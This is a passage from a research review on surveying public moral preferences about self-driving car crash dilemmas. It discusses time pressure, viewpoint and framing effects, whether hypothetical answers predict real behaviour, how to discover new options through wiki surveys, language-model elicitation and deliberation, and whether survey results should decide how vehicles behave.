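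When the car carried a second passenger, only 4% of hurried participants who imagined being the pedestrian chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 60% of those who had time. Each group had only about 50 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

A more serious weakness of the online studies is that the researchers excluded hurried participants who took longer than seven seconds and unhurried ones who took less. This removed a quarter of the sample in the first study. Random assignment had made the two groups comparable, but after the exclusions the unhurried group contained only people who chose to take their time, and such people may have different moral views.

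The seventh study avoided this problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people made 84 decisions each. The software enforced the time limits, and the researchers excluded nobody. The table shows how often participants sacrificed the pedestrians.

| Viewpoint | Up to 5 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 32% | 43% |
| Observer | 39% | 50% |
| Passenger | 55% | 58% |

In this study, viewpoint mattered more than time and changed which side most answers favoured. But every participant took all three viewpoints in turn, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and answered to fit it.

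Frank and colleagues suggest that hurried people follow a simple moral rule against harming pedestrians, while people with time to think try to save the most lives. Their suggestion draws on the dual-process theory of moral judgment, in which a fast, emotional process competes with a slower, calculating one. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* calls the evidence for the theory contradictory and objects that researchers who label answers "utilitarian" or "deontological" have already assumed the theory is correct. The choice between one pedestrian and one passenger also does not test the theory, because neither answer saves more lives.

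Details that should not matter also affected the answers. One study used pictures of a self-driving car with the passenger in either the front or the back. Neither picture showed a driver or a steering wheel. Among people who imagined being the passenger, 18% sacrificed the pedestrian when the passenger sat in the front, compared with 45% when the passenger sat in the back. The researchers think a person in the usual driver's seat seems more responsible for what the car does.

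In another study, people were unexpectedly less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed at a red light, the reverse of one of the Moral Machine's stronger preferences. The cause was apparently an ambiguous drawing, since participants might have thought the red light was for the car. When the researchers drew the lights more clearly for the laboratory study, the odds of sacrificing a pedestrian were 3.6 times as high if the pedestrian had broken the rules.

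Viewpoint does not always have an effect. In an online experiment in November 2021, 406 people judged eight crashes as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, with either 15 seconds or unlimited time. They wanted the car to swerve and spare the pedestrians in 62.5% of cases, and this share was almost the same from every viewpoint. Time pressure made them more likely to choose swerving, which fits the Danish results. In 18.9% of cases, they said they had no preference. Some people whose choice would otherwise have depended on viewpoint may have given this answer instead.

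The same participants then read six descriptions of automated cars and rated how likely they would be to use each. Their willingness fell after they read crash statistics and rose after they read comparisons with human drivers. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, so the order could explain part of the change. The results still suggest that stated intentions to use a driverless car depend heavily on what people have just read.

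If viewpoint affects the answer, someone has to decide which viewpoint counts. One solution is to ask people to choose as if they did not know who they would be, which the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested this method in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019). Participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, then answered the ordinary version of the dilemma. Across seven experiments, including one about self-driving cars, this exercise made them more likely to favour the option that helped the most people.

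The effect is unsurprising for cars, given the odds in the earlier example of one passenger and ten pedestrians. It is more interesting that the exercise still influenced people when they returned to the ordinary question. Their new answer is not necessarily their true preference, though. Someone who thinks a car should never steer into a bystander could reject the exercise for leaving out what matters, without making any mistake about probabilities. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* mentions a less demanding idea from Martin and colleagues, who suggest that the gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy may close if people explicitly consider both the passengers' and the pedestrians' positions.

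### From answers to actions

Virtual reality brings respondents closer to acting. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. An obstacle emerged from fog in each lane, and the driver chose a lane with the arrow keys. The obstacles included objects, animals and people of various ages. Drivers had four seconds to react in some trials and one second in others.

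A simple model that gave each obstacle a single value predicted about 92% of drivers' choices when they had four seconds to choose, but only 81% when they had one. In trials where one lane was empty, drivers still hit the obstacle 2.8% of the time with four seconds and 12% of the time with one. The researchers treated these collisions as mistakes, and saw the inconsistency under time pressure as an argument for letting an algorithm decide.

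They also argued that the algorithm should follow human decisions made in the same context. Both views are difficult to hold together, at least about the one-second trials. A driver with one second to decide is not in the same context as a programmer with months, and a car that copied the driver would also copy the wrong key presses. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* likewise offers its virtual drivers' choices between two lanes as a possible guideline for automated vehicles. To use the choices this way, researchers would also need to know whether the drivers, on reflection, would want them to become a rule.

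People driving in virtual scenes and survey respondents mostly agree about whom to spare. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared text with realistic scenes in two studies with 178 participants in total. Across formats, participants saved children in about 90% of cases, elderly people in about 10% and women in about 60%. A four-second limit had no clear effect compared with unlimited time, but a limit of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds weakened the preference for younger people. Realism had its clearest effect in one of the studies, where participants spared elderly people more often in the realistic scenes than in the text. This may be because some participants found it hard to tell elderly characters from younger adults, whereas the text stated who was elderly.

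Answers to other dilemmas depend much more on the format. In *Virtual Morality*, an experiment on whether to push someone off a footbridge to save five others, about 10% of people who read the dilemma chose to push, compared with up to 70% of those in virtual reality, according to the summary by Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues. The footbridge case makes people choose between following a rule against killing someone directly and reducing the number of deaths, whereas the traffic studies mainly ask them to compare possible victims. This may explain why the traffic results carry over more easily between formats. But agreement between text and simulation results does not show that either predicts what people would do if someone could really be hurt.

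Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, came closer to testing that in an experiment with 208 people. Participants first answered a set of hypothetical trolley dilemmas. Later, some faced a machine that was apparently about to give five mice an electric shock, and they could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but these participants did not know that. Others only imagined the situation.

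People's answers to the trolley dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the real button, though they did predict how much doubt and discomfort people felt. People who only imagined the mice were also about twice as likely to let the five mice receive the shock as those who faced the real choice. Bostyn and Roets (2019) calculated in their reply to critics, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, that their study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one they had found between the trolley dilemmas and the imagined mouse dilemma. The study is therefore strong evidence against a link of that size with real behaviour, but it could have missed a weaker one.

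In *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Bostyn says that hypothetical dilemmas measure something closely related to real moral thinking, but warns that research based only on them may miss important influences on behaviour. Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared hypothetical and real-life dilemmas several years earlier. One of these studies, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), began by moving a hypothetical trolley problem into a more familiar setting. In the usual version, people's judgments depend on the role of the person who has to act. This effect reversed in the familiar setting, so even the direction of a result may not carry over from one kind of dilemma to another.

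The trolley answers failed to predict who would press the button, but this matters less for a programmed car. Survey respondents will not be at the controls, and a regulator does not need to know what each of them would do in an emergency. The change in the average is more worrying. If hypothetical questions make people more reluctant to cause harm than they are in reality, a survey could understate support for cars that swerve to save more lives. Alternatively, people may press the button under the pressure of the moment but not want a machine to do the same. The mouse experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody in it had to set a rule for later cases.

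*Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports that people in several studies wanted human drivers and automated vehicles to make similar choices. This suggests that opinions about drivers also apply to cars. But those studies compare opinions about what drivers and cars should do, and a driver's reflexes may match neither. Testing whether a survey about programming predicts behaviour would require looking at how people act on the programmed rule, such as whether they buy a car that follows it, vote for it, or keep using the cars after the rule has led to someone's death.

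### Noise or construction?

People whose answers change might have a settled preference but report it with some error, because they are tired, distracted or torn between nearly equal options. Or they might have no preference about such an unusual case until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff set out this contrast in a 1991 article on measuring people's values, whose title includes the question "Is there anything in there?" At one extreme, people have a ready answer to almost any question; at the other, they have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply in each new case. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had found some of the best-known evidence that people construct their preferences when asked. Offered a likely chance of a small prize or an unlikely chance of a large one, many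 people choose the likely win but put a higher price on the other bet. People pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing, so the two methods produce different preferences.

Random errors cancel out over many answers, so a larger survey gets closer to people's real preferences if they already have them. But if people construct their preferences when asked, more answers only measure more precisely how people answer that particular question.

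Repeating the same question cannot separate random error from the effect of viewpoint. Suppose a respondent judges the same crash ten times as the pedestrian and ten times as the passenger, and wants the car to swerve nine times as the pedestrian and three times as the passenger. The answers are fairly consistent within each viewpoint, but the viewpoint largely determines the answer. If the respondent had one settled view and made only random errors, the two totals would be about the same. The differences between viewpoints in the Danish laboratory are therefore hard to explain by random error alone.

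Answers that change when respondents imagine themselves in the scenario do not prove that people construct their preferences while answering, because someone could have a settled preference for saving themselves. A better test is to change a detail that respondents consider irrelevant, such as which seat the passenger occupies. Researchers could then show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. If people call one answer a mistake and keep to the other however the next question is worded, they probably had a settled view that one version of the question distorted. If their choice depends on which version they saw last, they more likely constructed the preference while answering.

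Asking the same question three times also shows whether changes in people's answers last. Suppose someone has a fixed probability p of choosing "swerve" each time. The chance that their first two answers differ is 2p(1 − p), and the chance that they change and then change back is p(1 − p). So whatever p is, half of those who change their answer should change back, whereas none should if they have changed their minds for good.

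Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants a third time. Judgments that had crossed the midpoint once had almost five times the odds of crossing it again as those that had not, and the researchers concluded that most changes did not last. But only 12% of judgments crossed the midpoint between the second and third rounds. Together, these figures imply that roughly a third of the changed judgments changed back. Random answering would have reversed about half, so some changes may have lasted, although the comparison is approximate, partly because people could also move to the midpoint itself. The comparison also cannot distinguish error from preferences that people construct afresh each time, since either would reverse about half of the changes.

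Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer of the patients' features in later sessions. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide to their preferences. But if they were saving effort, their earlier answers would be the better guide. A night's rest should cure tiredness, but people can also grow bored with a task over several days. Researchers could test whether participants were saving effort by paying them more for the last session and seeing whether they start using the other features again.

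Some people's answers may also change even though their views are settled. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who considers two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time without changing their mind. Offering a coin toss as an answer would identify many of these people.

Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why people change their answers, and should also ask for their reasons. But the reasons people give are not always reliable evidence. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one, but some of these participants had not changed any of their ratings.

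## Can a survey reveal options that nobody has experienced?

A survey can show whether people would rather a car stayed on course or swerved, but not whether they would prefer a manoeuvre that nobody mentioned. Researchers have designed crash surveys almost entirely to find out how people rate options, rather than to discover new ones.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction for voting. In their example, the 2016 Brexit referendum let people choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union, so even a popular compromise could not have won. They add that earlier work on automating decisions from people's preferences, including the voting procedure that Noothigattu and colleagues built from Moral Machine answers, predicted preferences among fixed alternatives and did not generate new alternatives.

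A model that assigns weights to an option's attributes can still be applied to new options, whereas a ranking of staying on course above swerving contains no information about any other manoeuvre.

### Scoring an option that no respondent has seen

Suppose a self-driving car loses its brakes on a motorway, with a road worker some way ahead. Another self-driving car in the next lane could move in front of it, let it run gently into its rear bumper, and brake to slow both cars. Human drivers could hardly coordinate this in a few seconds, but connected cars might.

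The earlier respondent gives a death a weight of 3 and a unit of property damage a weight of 1. If staying and swerving have the same outcomes as before, their utilities are −3 and −7. The coordinated stop kills nobody but damages two cars, so its utility is −2. A logit model with b = 1 predicts that the respondent would choose the coordinated stop 73% of the time, although nobody has answered a question about it.

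The coordinated stop combines familiar attributes in a new way, which is the easiest kind of option to score. The prediction still assumes that deaths and damage combine as they did in the options people judged. But respondents may ignore a dented bumper when they are choosing who dies, but care about it when nobody dies. A prediction based on those dilemmas would then give damage too little weight. Researchers could check this by including questions in which one option harms nobody.

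Scoring an option is riskier when it lies outside the range that respondents judged. Connected cars could share how many people they carry, and each could then shift its lane position slightly to give the fuller vehicle more room. The German survey on lane position covered cars with one to five passengers, so it does not show what participants would have wanted for a coach carrying 50. Their answers fit a rule that counts every passenger equally, but they fit equally well a rule that counts passengers equally up to five and leaves out the rest. Under the first rule, hitting the coach is 50 times as bad as hitting a car with one passenger, and under the second it is only five times as bad. A few answers about coaches would help to choose between these rules, but more answers about cars would not.

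The model cannot estimate how much people care about an attribute that the survey never included. In the coordinated stop, the people in the helping car were safe until their car moved into danger, and they may not have agreed to this. If respondents object to this with a weight of 3, the utility of the coordinated stop falls from −2 to −5, and its predicted share falls from 73% to 12%. The original answers are equally consistent with an objection of 3 and with no objection. Sharing passenger counts has a similar problem, since respondents might worry about privacy, or about owners who program their cars to report five passengers when they carry one.

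Researchers can add attributes to a survey once they have thought of them. For example, *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (2026) presented 1,032 Korean respondents with choices that varied the car's ethical logic, its safety, and who is liable for an accident. Liability is not among the Moral Machine's nine attributes, so no analysis of its answers could have shown how much liability matters.

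A motion planner can compare a huge number of possible manoeuvres, and if it scores them with weights from a survey, the highest-scoring one may be something no human has considered. This gives defenders of attribute models a good reply to the charge that surveys can only confirm what researchers already had in mind. But a long search also favours manoeuvres whose drawbacks the model leaves out. The coordinated stop, for example, could rank first because the model omits the people in the helping car. People therefore need to judge the highest-scoring manoeuvre directly.

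### A lottery that the model underrates

Random choice is a useful test of how well a model predicts reactions to a new option, because researchers have since asked people about it. Suppose two outcomes have utilities u₁ and u₂, and a car could also choose between them with a 50% chance of each. The standard assumption about risk is that a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability. The utility of this one is then (u₁ + u₂)/2. With b = 1, the logit model gives it the following share:

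P(lottery) = exp[(u₁ + u₂)/2] / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + exp[(u₁ + u₂)/2])

If d is the difference u₁ − u₂, dividing the top and bottom by exp[(u₁ + u₂)/2] gives:

P(lottery) = 1 / [1 + exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2)] = 1 / [1 + 2cosh(d/2)]

The function cosh(x) is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). It equals 1 when x is zero and grows as x moves away from zero in either direction. The lottery's share is therefore largest, at one third, when the two outcomes are equally good. It falls to about 24% if the outcomes differ by 2, and to about 12% if they differ by 4.

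Changing b does not raise this limit, because it only replaces d with b × d. Letting d differ between respondents does not raise it either, because each person still chooses the lottery with a probability of at most one third, so the average cannot be higher.

But when Paulo and colleagues offered random choice, respondents chose it in about 67% of answers, at least twice the predicted share. The gap is too large to be a statistical accident. The model fails because it accounts only for the lottery's outcomes, and many respondents evidently liked something about how the lottery selects the victim.

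We can repair the model by adding a term k to the lottery's utility, to represent the appeal of impartiality:

P(lottery) = exp(k) / [exp(k) + 2cosh(d/2)]

Let k be the lottery's value relative to the average value of the two original outcomes. If those outcomes are equally good, a k of about 1.4 gives the observed 67% choosing the lottery. If their values differ by 2, k has to be about 1.8. A forced choice between the two outcomes can't reveal k, because the probability of choosing the first is 1 / [1 + exp(−d)], which depends only on d, the difference in their values. The Moral Machine's 40 million decisions are therefore equally consistent with a population that strongly favors lotteries and one that strongly opposes them.

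Once somebody has offered one impartial option, the model can help evaluate others. Over many crashes, alternating between two kinds of victim has the same average outcome as choosing at random. If respondents value both rules only for their outcomes and impartiality, the repaired model predicts that alternation will get the same share as random choice, 67%. The actual share was slightly lower, at 61%, perhaps because alternation seems more calculated, but the prediction was much closer than the original model's limit of one third.

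It is also unclear whether k measures impartiality. Some respondents may choose a lottery to avoid responsibility, and a term fitted to their answers would still be labelled "impartiality". Researchers would learn more by adding options that separate the two motives, but they would have to think of those options too.

### Asking people what is missing

The simplest way to find missing options is to ask an open question. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) describes an experiment in which researchers asked people what they value in a job. When respondents saw a list of five answers, almost all of them picked one, so the results gave no sign that anything was missing. When others answered in their own words, nearly 60% gave an answer that was not on the list.

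Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot fall back on a safe default policy when it encounters a choice it had treated as impossible. A survey researcher who receives an unexpected answer, such as "scrape along the wall", could instead add it to the list of options and ask other people about it.

Salganik and Levy built this step into a new kind of survey. In a pairwise wiki survey, respondents see two ideas at a time and vote for the better one or answer "I can't decide". They can also add their own ideas for later respondents to vote on. Each idea gets a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another idea chosen at random.

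The New York City Mayor's Office used this method in 2010 to collect proposals for a greener city, starting with 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 respondents cast 31,893 votes and contributed 464 more ideas. The office accepted 244 of these after removing inappropriate and duplicate ones. Respondents had contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. In a similar survey on education by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), respondents contributed seven of the top ten.

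On average, respondents' ideas did less well than officials' ideas. In New York, about 3% of contributed ideas reached the top ten, compared with 8% of the office's own. Salganik and Levy likewise found that contributed ideas had lower scores on average. Contributed ideas still produced many of the winners, including 80% of the top ten in New York, where they made up 91% of the final pool, because there were many of them and their quality varied widely. This is an advantage for discovery, since a few excellent ideas can justify collecting many poor ones.

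Some of the winners contained new information. One respondent proposed connecting ships to the electricity grid so that their engines would not idle in port. An official said this linked freight with energy, which the office usually handled separately. Other winners mainly rephrased existing goals. The top idea in New York was to keep the drinking water clean by banning fracking in the city's watershed. The office would have spoken more generally of protecting the watershed.

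Neither survey concerned driving, and a crash survey would need stricter screening because people may vote for options that a vehicle couldn't carry out. If respondents could add options to the brake-failure dilemma, someone would suggest stopping the car, and that option would probably win almost every vote. Engineers would first have to decide whether the car could stop by using its motor, a barrier or another vehicle.

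For *Human Driver's Reasoning on Moral Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Lee, Kang and Lee (2022) interviewed 33 Korean adults, asking them to imagine driving towards an unavoidable crash and to say everything they thought and felt while deciding. The researchers based the scenarios on real crashes in a US government database and on interviews with six drivers. Fourteen participants centred their reasoning on the safety of their own vehicle, ten on justice and nine on the situation, with guilt playing a central part.

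Lee and colleagues report no new manoeuvres, but they were looking for values. They did find considerations that could become survey attributes. One participant wanted to minimise the chance of death because people can recover from serious injuries in hospital. The Moral Machine cannot measure how people weigh injury against death, because its characters either die or survive. Another participant wondered how they could live with having killed someone. That concern may not apply to a car's passenger, so researchers cannot assume that all of a driver's reasons apply to a self-driving car. The classification is also rough, since two raters reached only fair agreement on how to label what people had said (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

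Longer discussions let people question the assumptions behind a problem. In France, Missions Publiques (2019), which runs citizens' debates, brought together 361 people in five regions for a day to discuss driverless vehicles. Participants could reject proposals they disliked. Missions Publiques' *Citizens' debate on driverless vehicles* describes an international series that year in which nearly 700 people worked together on likely or desirable scenarios.

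A British project, the Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023), went into more depth, with workshops held over three weeks in a rural area, a town and a city. The 177 core participants learned about self-driving vehicles, discussed them and rode in one. They wanted a gradual introduction, priority for shared and public transport, and vehicles in various shapes and sizes to suit different needs. These requirements for a transport system would help a council plan a bus service, but they do not specify where a car should drive between a cyclist and a lorry.

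Organisers could use the same format for risk on the road. They could show participants the cyclist and the lorry, ask them what they want to achieve, and only then discuss what the car might do. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney recommends this order in a method he calls value-focused thinking. Keeney observed that people usually start with the obvious alternatives and then look for reasons to choose between them. He advises listing objectives first and using each one to prompt new alternatives.

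The car's objectives might be to keep the cyclist alive, keep the passengers alive and arrive soon. Respondents asked how to keep everyone alive could suggest waiting behind the cyclist or asking a connected lorry to slow down, options they would not reach if asked only whether the car should move left or right. Experiments by Johannes Siebert and Keeney found that people thought of more and better alternatives when prompted with objectives. However, those experiments concerned participants' own decisions, such as choosing an internship, which people know far more about than most survey respondents know about vehicle control.

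People also overlook objectives. In research by Keeney, Samuel Bond and Kurt Carlson, participants listed what mattered to them in a decision and then saw a longer list. Their own lists had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as important. An interviewer who accepts the first list could therefore miss options for the same reason that a respondent never thinks of the wall.

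### Options from software

Language models can supply suggestions at almost no cost. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested generative active task elicitation, in which a model questions people to learn their preferences. The 388 participants either answered the model's questions for five minutes or used a comparison method, such as writing a paragraph about their views. The researchers then measured how well GPT-4 predicted each person's answers to new cases.

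One of the three topics was when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked people yes-or-no questions, asked them open questions, or invented scenarios for them to judge. One participant approved of someone stealing from a large company to feed their family, but added that stealing to get back at the company would be wrong. A fixed list of considerations might have omitted the motive for stealing.

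For bread theft, all three kinds of questioning gave better predictions than GPT-4 made with no information about the person. The yes-or-no questions also gave better predictions than participants' own paragraphs, but not significantly so, with about 30 people per method. Participants reported that the questions raised matters they had not considered. This is useful evidence that questions can help people discover new considerations, but it relies on participants' own ratings, and the new matters were circumstances that affect a judgment, not new actions.

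People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. On bread theft, they first rated the coverage of their own text at 5.4 out of 7, but lowered this to 4.8 after seeing the test cases. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 play imaginary people, such as a follower of Kant's ethics. These simulations were a good guide to which methods worked best for articles and email addresses, but not for moral questions, where they could not replace human judges.

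Other systems generate positions for a group. In Fish and colleagues' method, a language model writes a statement that as many members of a group as possible would support, and predicts how well any statement represents a given person. An algorithm uses these statements and predictions to assemble a short list in which each statement represents an equal share of the participants. The researchers proved that if the model's answers were perfect, every sufficiently large group with similar views would be represented. This result covers all possible statements, not just those that participants wrote.

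In a trial on abortion policy, the system turned the opinions of 100 US residents into five statements. The researchers then assigned each person in a new sample of 100 to one statement, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended the guarantees to models that make mistakes and let users limit the total length of the list. They applied the method to drug reviews and to a public discussion about improving a city.

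The Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for a single statement that a whole group can accept. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts 16 possible group statements. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), each participant has a separate model, trained on their earlier rankings, that predicts how they would rank the drafts. A voting rule then selects a winner. The process repeats until there are four winners, which the participants themselves rank. Participants often preferred the result to statements by human mediators.

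Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, studied how many drafts are enough, using a version of the minority veto described earlier. To block a statement, a group containing a share s of the voters must agree that a share greater than 1 − s + ε of the generator's output is better. A smaller tolerance ε makes blocking easier. The researchers proved that at least a share ε of the generator's output always survives the veto, and gave a method that finds a surviving statement with high probability. The number of drafts it needs grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many. They also proved that no method can succeed with substantially fewer drafts in the worst case.

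This guarantee depends on what the generator tends to produce. Suppose 1% of its drafts about the cyclist and the lorry would include the option of waiting. The chance that 16 independent drafts all omit it is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. For all 64 drafts behind the four finalists, the chance is still about 53%. If the generator never produces a draft with that option, no number of drafts or votes will help. Chooi and colleagues tested their method on statements and preferences that ChatGPT had generated, so they did not test how well it would cover real people's options.

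Software that writes statements can also stop at wording that nobody objects to. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and drafted rules for groups of AI agents working together. The discussions produced varied ideas, including human approval for high-stakes actions and rules resembling the legal protection of whistleblowers. But the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. A rule that cars should "protect everyone wherever possible" might win similar agreement without specifying what a car should do.

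To create real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues switched to the task of dividing a budget among four fixed priorities. In their 746-person study, participants compared ways of reaching a division, and most preferred joining the discussion themselves to having an agent speak for them. The participants did not judge the ideas from the 1,000 earlier discussions, so the study is good evidence about how people like to participate, but not about whether the software had found options that people would want.

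In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), people judged a newly generated option. An AI system learned to design a rule for sharing a group's revenue in an economic game played for real money. The rule reduced the initial differences in wealth and penalised players who contributed too little. Players received shares under this rule and under one that humans had designed, and a majority voted for the AI's rule. It was also more popular than rules that human players had designed.

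A similar process could work for vehicles. Software would search for manoeuvres in a simulator, which would reject any that are physically impossible. People would watch the rest and vote, and the software would use their votes to guide its next search. That would answer two objections to written suggestions, since every option would be feasible in the simulator and specific enough for a car to follow. But the tests described here concerned bread theft, public policy, drug reviews and sharing money, so a trial on driving would be needed to find out whether the methods produce useful manoeuvres or merely impressive ones.

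### Judging the unfamiliar

Even if a simulator finds a coordinated stop, people may not have a clear opinion of a manoeuvre they have never experienced. In a 1980 essay, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein argued that people are most likely to have clear preferences about matters that are familiar, simple and directly experienced. A coordinated stop is none of these. If respondents construct a preference when asked, it may depend largely on how the survey describes the manoeuvre. For example, "the other car helps" and "the other car puts its passengers at risk" are both accurate, but they may produce different answers.

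Fischhoff suggested that when researchers ask unfamiliar questions, they help people work out how their basic values apply, for example by presenting several perspectives on the same issue. It is difficult to do this without pushing people towards an answer. Li and colleagues found no sign of such a push in their study, where people who had answered GPT-4's questions judged the test cases much like people who had written a paragraph on their own. But GPT-4 was asking about participants' views, not promoting a proposal, and the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

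Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like. Some also change what people want, as becoming a parent often does. In the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know how good or bad such an experience will be for them until they have it, so they cannot choose rationally by comparing its value with that of the alternatives.

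People may be unable to predict how they would feel after surviving because a car steered into somebody else. A respondent might approve of the rule that saved them and later find the memory unbearable, or might expect guilt and then feel none. If so, people's predictions are weak evidence about whether they would want to live with the rule.

But many judgments about crashes do not depend on knowing what an experience is like. Respondents can reasonably prefer one death to two without knowing what it is like to die in a collision, and they can object to putting uninvolved passengers at risk without having been such a passenger. Paul's argument is a serious problem for questions about how it would feel to ride in a car that follows a certain rule, but a much smaller one for questions about which rule is fair.

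Description can also make an unfamiliar option easier to imagine. At the start of the British workshops, people in the town and the rural area thought self-driving vehicles would suit cities better, while people in the city thought they would suit towns and the countryside. The researchers took this to mean that participants struggled to picture the vehicles where they lived. Information then broadened participants' ideas of what the vehicles could do. The idea of summoning a vehicle made people think of new ways to travel, and examples from companies already using the technology made it seem more real.

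The workshop results may not show what the wider public would think after receiving the same information. The participants were already more optimistic about technology than the project's other groups before the workshop began. The fact that influenced them most was how many collisions involve human error. This is relevant to whether self-driving vehicles could improve safety, but not to how they should divide the remaining risk, so learning it can make people more confident about a question it doesn't address.

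Trial use can teach passengers things that are hard to put into words, such as whether a car feels too close to a lorry or whether a ten-second wait is annoying. They may also get used to what bothered them at first, so their answers on the first day and the thirtieth could differ without either being a mistake. But no responsible trial can include a fatal crash. Even thousands of safe rides would give passengers little feeling for a risk of a few deaths in a billion manoeuvres, so they also need numbers to judge such risks.

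Simulation can partly make up for the lack of experience. To study the coordinated stop, researchers could give one random group a written description and another the same description followed by a simulation from inside the helping car. If the second group liked the manoeuvre less, the researchers could ask them why. Some might have been startled by the impact, which engineers could perhaps soften. Others might say that the car should have asked them first. Consent would then be the attribute missing from the original model, and it might suggest another option, in which cars help only if their passengers have agreed in advance.

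## Should survey results decide how vehicles behave?

Even if a survey measured people's preferences perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether cars should act on them. Supporters of using the results argue that citizens are entitled to a say, that widely shared judgments are evidence of what is right, and that people will reject cars whose behaviour they dislike. Critics reply that counting answers cannot settle a moral question, and that a majority has no right to decide whose life counts for less.

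### From "most people prefer" to "the car should"

In forced choices, most people want a car to spare the young. To conclude that cars should do so, we need another premise that connects what people prefer with what cars ought to do. Defenders of using survey results rely on different premises, and each premise calls for a different kind of survey.

The democratic argument starts from the idea that people should help shape the rules for the roads they use. Awad and colleagues asked policymakers to be, "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of how moral preferences differ between countries, but did not propose letting a poll settle the matter. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that a law can be legitimate without majority support if the public took part in making it, for example by electing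 the legislators. They also argue that while a government is still choosing between policies, matching public preferences counts in a policy's favour, although other considerations can outweigh it.

A survey used to decide how vehicles behave should represent the people who will live under the rule. A website visitor in Brazil, for example, has no claim to a say in German traffic law. The survey should also count how many of the people affected favour each option, which the average marginal component effect (AMCE) does not do.

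Savulescu and colleagues also think that people's intuitions about particular cases can be evidence in moral reasoning, unless prejudice or bias explains them. An intuition shared by people in very different cultures is harder to dismiss as a local prejudice, so for this argument the number of countries in the Moral Machine matters more than the number of responses. Widespread agreement can still be wrong, since people almost everywhere once believed that women should be subordinate to men. Someone who wants evidence of what is right would also prefer the judgments of people who have heard the objections to their view, even if those people are not a representative sample.

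The argument from backlash does not assume that the public is right. Awad and colleagues wrote that ethicists' work would be useless if citizens disagreed with their solution and refused the cars. They warned that a government that gives children no special protection must be ready for a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. To forecast these reactions, researchers would have to learn what people will do and what will anger them, which may differ from their survey choices.

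Moral relativism, the view that moral truth depends on the beliefs or practices of individuals or groups, provides a further premise for letting survey results decide how vehicles behave. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, point out that giving weight to public preferences fits more easily with relativism than with the view that a single morality applies to everyone. But when a quarter of decisions go the other way, a relativist still has to explain why the majority is the group whose beliefs count.

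### Majorities and rights

The moral philosopher John Harris rejected the whole project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), comparing it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would like. He argued that public morality develops over a long time through history, art, literature and personal experience, and that quick clicks in something like a computer game capture none of this.

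Harris also appealed to English law. In 1884, a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they did it to save their own lives and a third man's. In a later case, judges let surgeons separate conjoined twins, knowing the weaker twin would die, but only after careful legal proceedings. Harris thought it hugely naive to believe that sampling opinion could settle such questions in advance.

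Paulo and colleagues accept that majorities can be wrong, but reply that philosophers can be wrong too. They cite Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no level of philosophical expertise that reduced the influence of wording and question order on moral judgments. They also note that in a constitutional democracy, almost any preference with majority support may become law if it does not violate fundamental rights. A preference that conflicts with current law may therefore be a reason to change the law.

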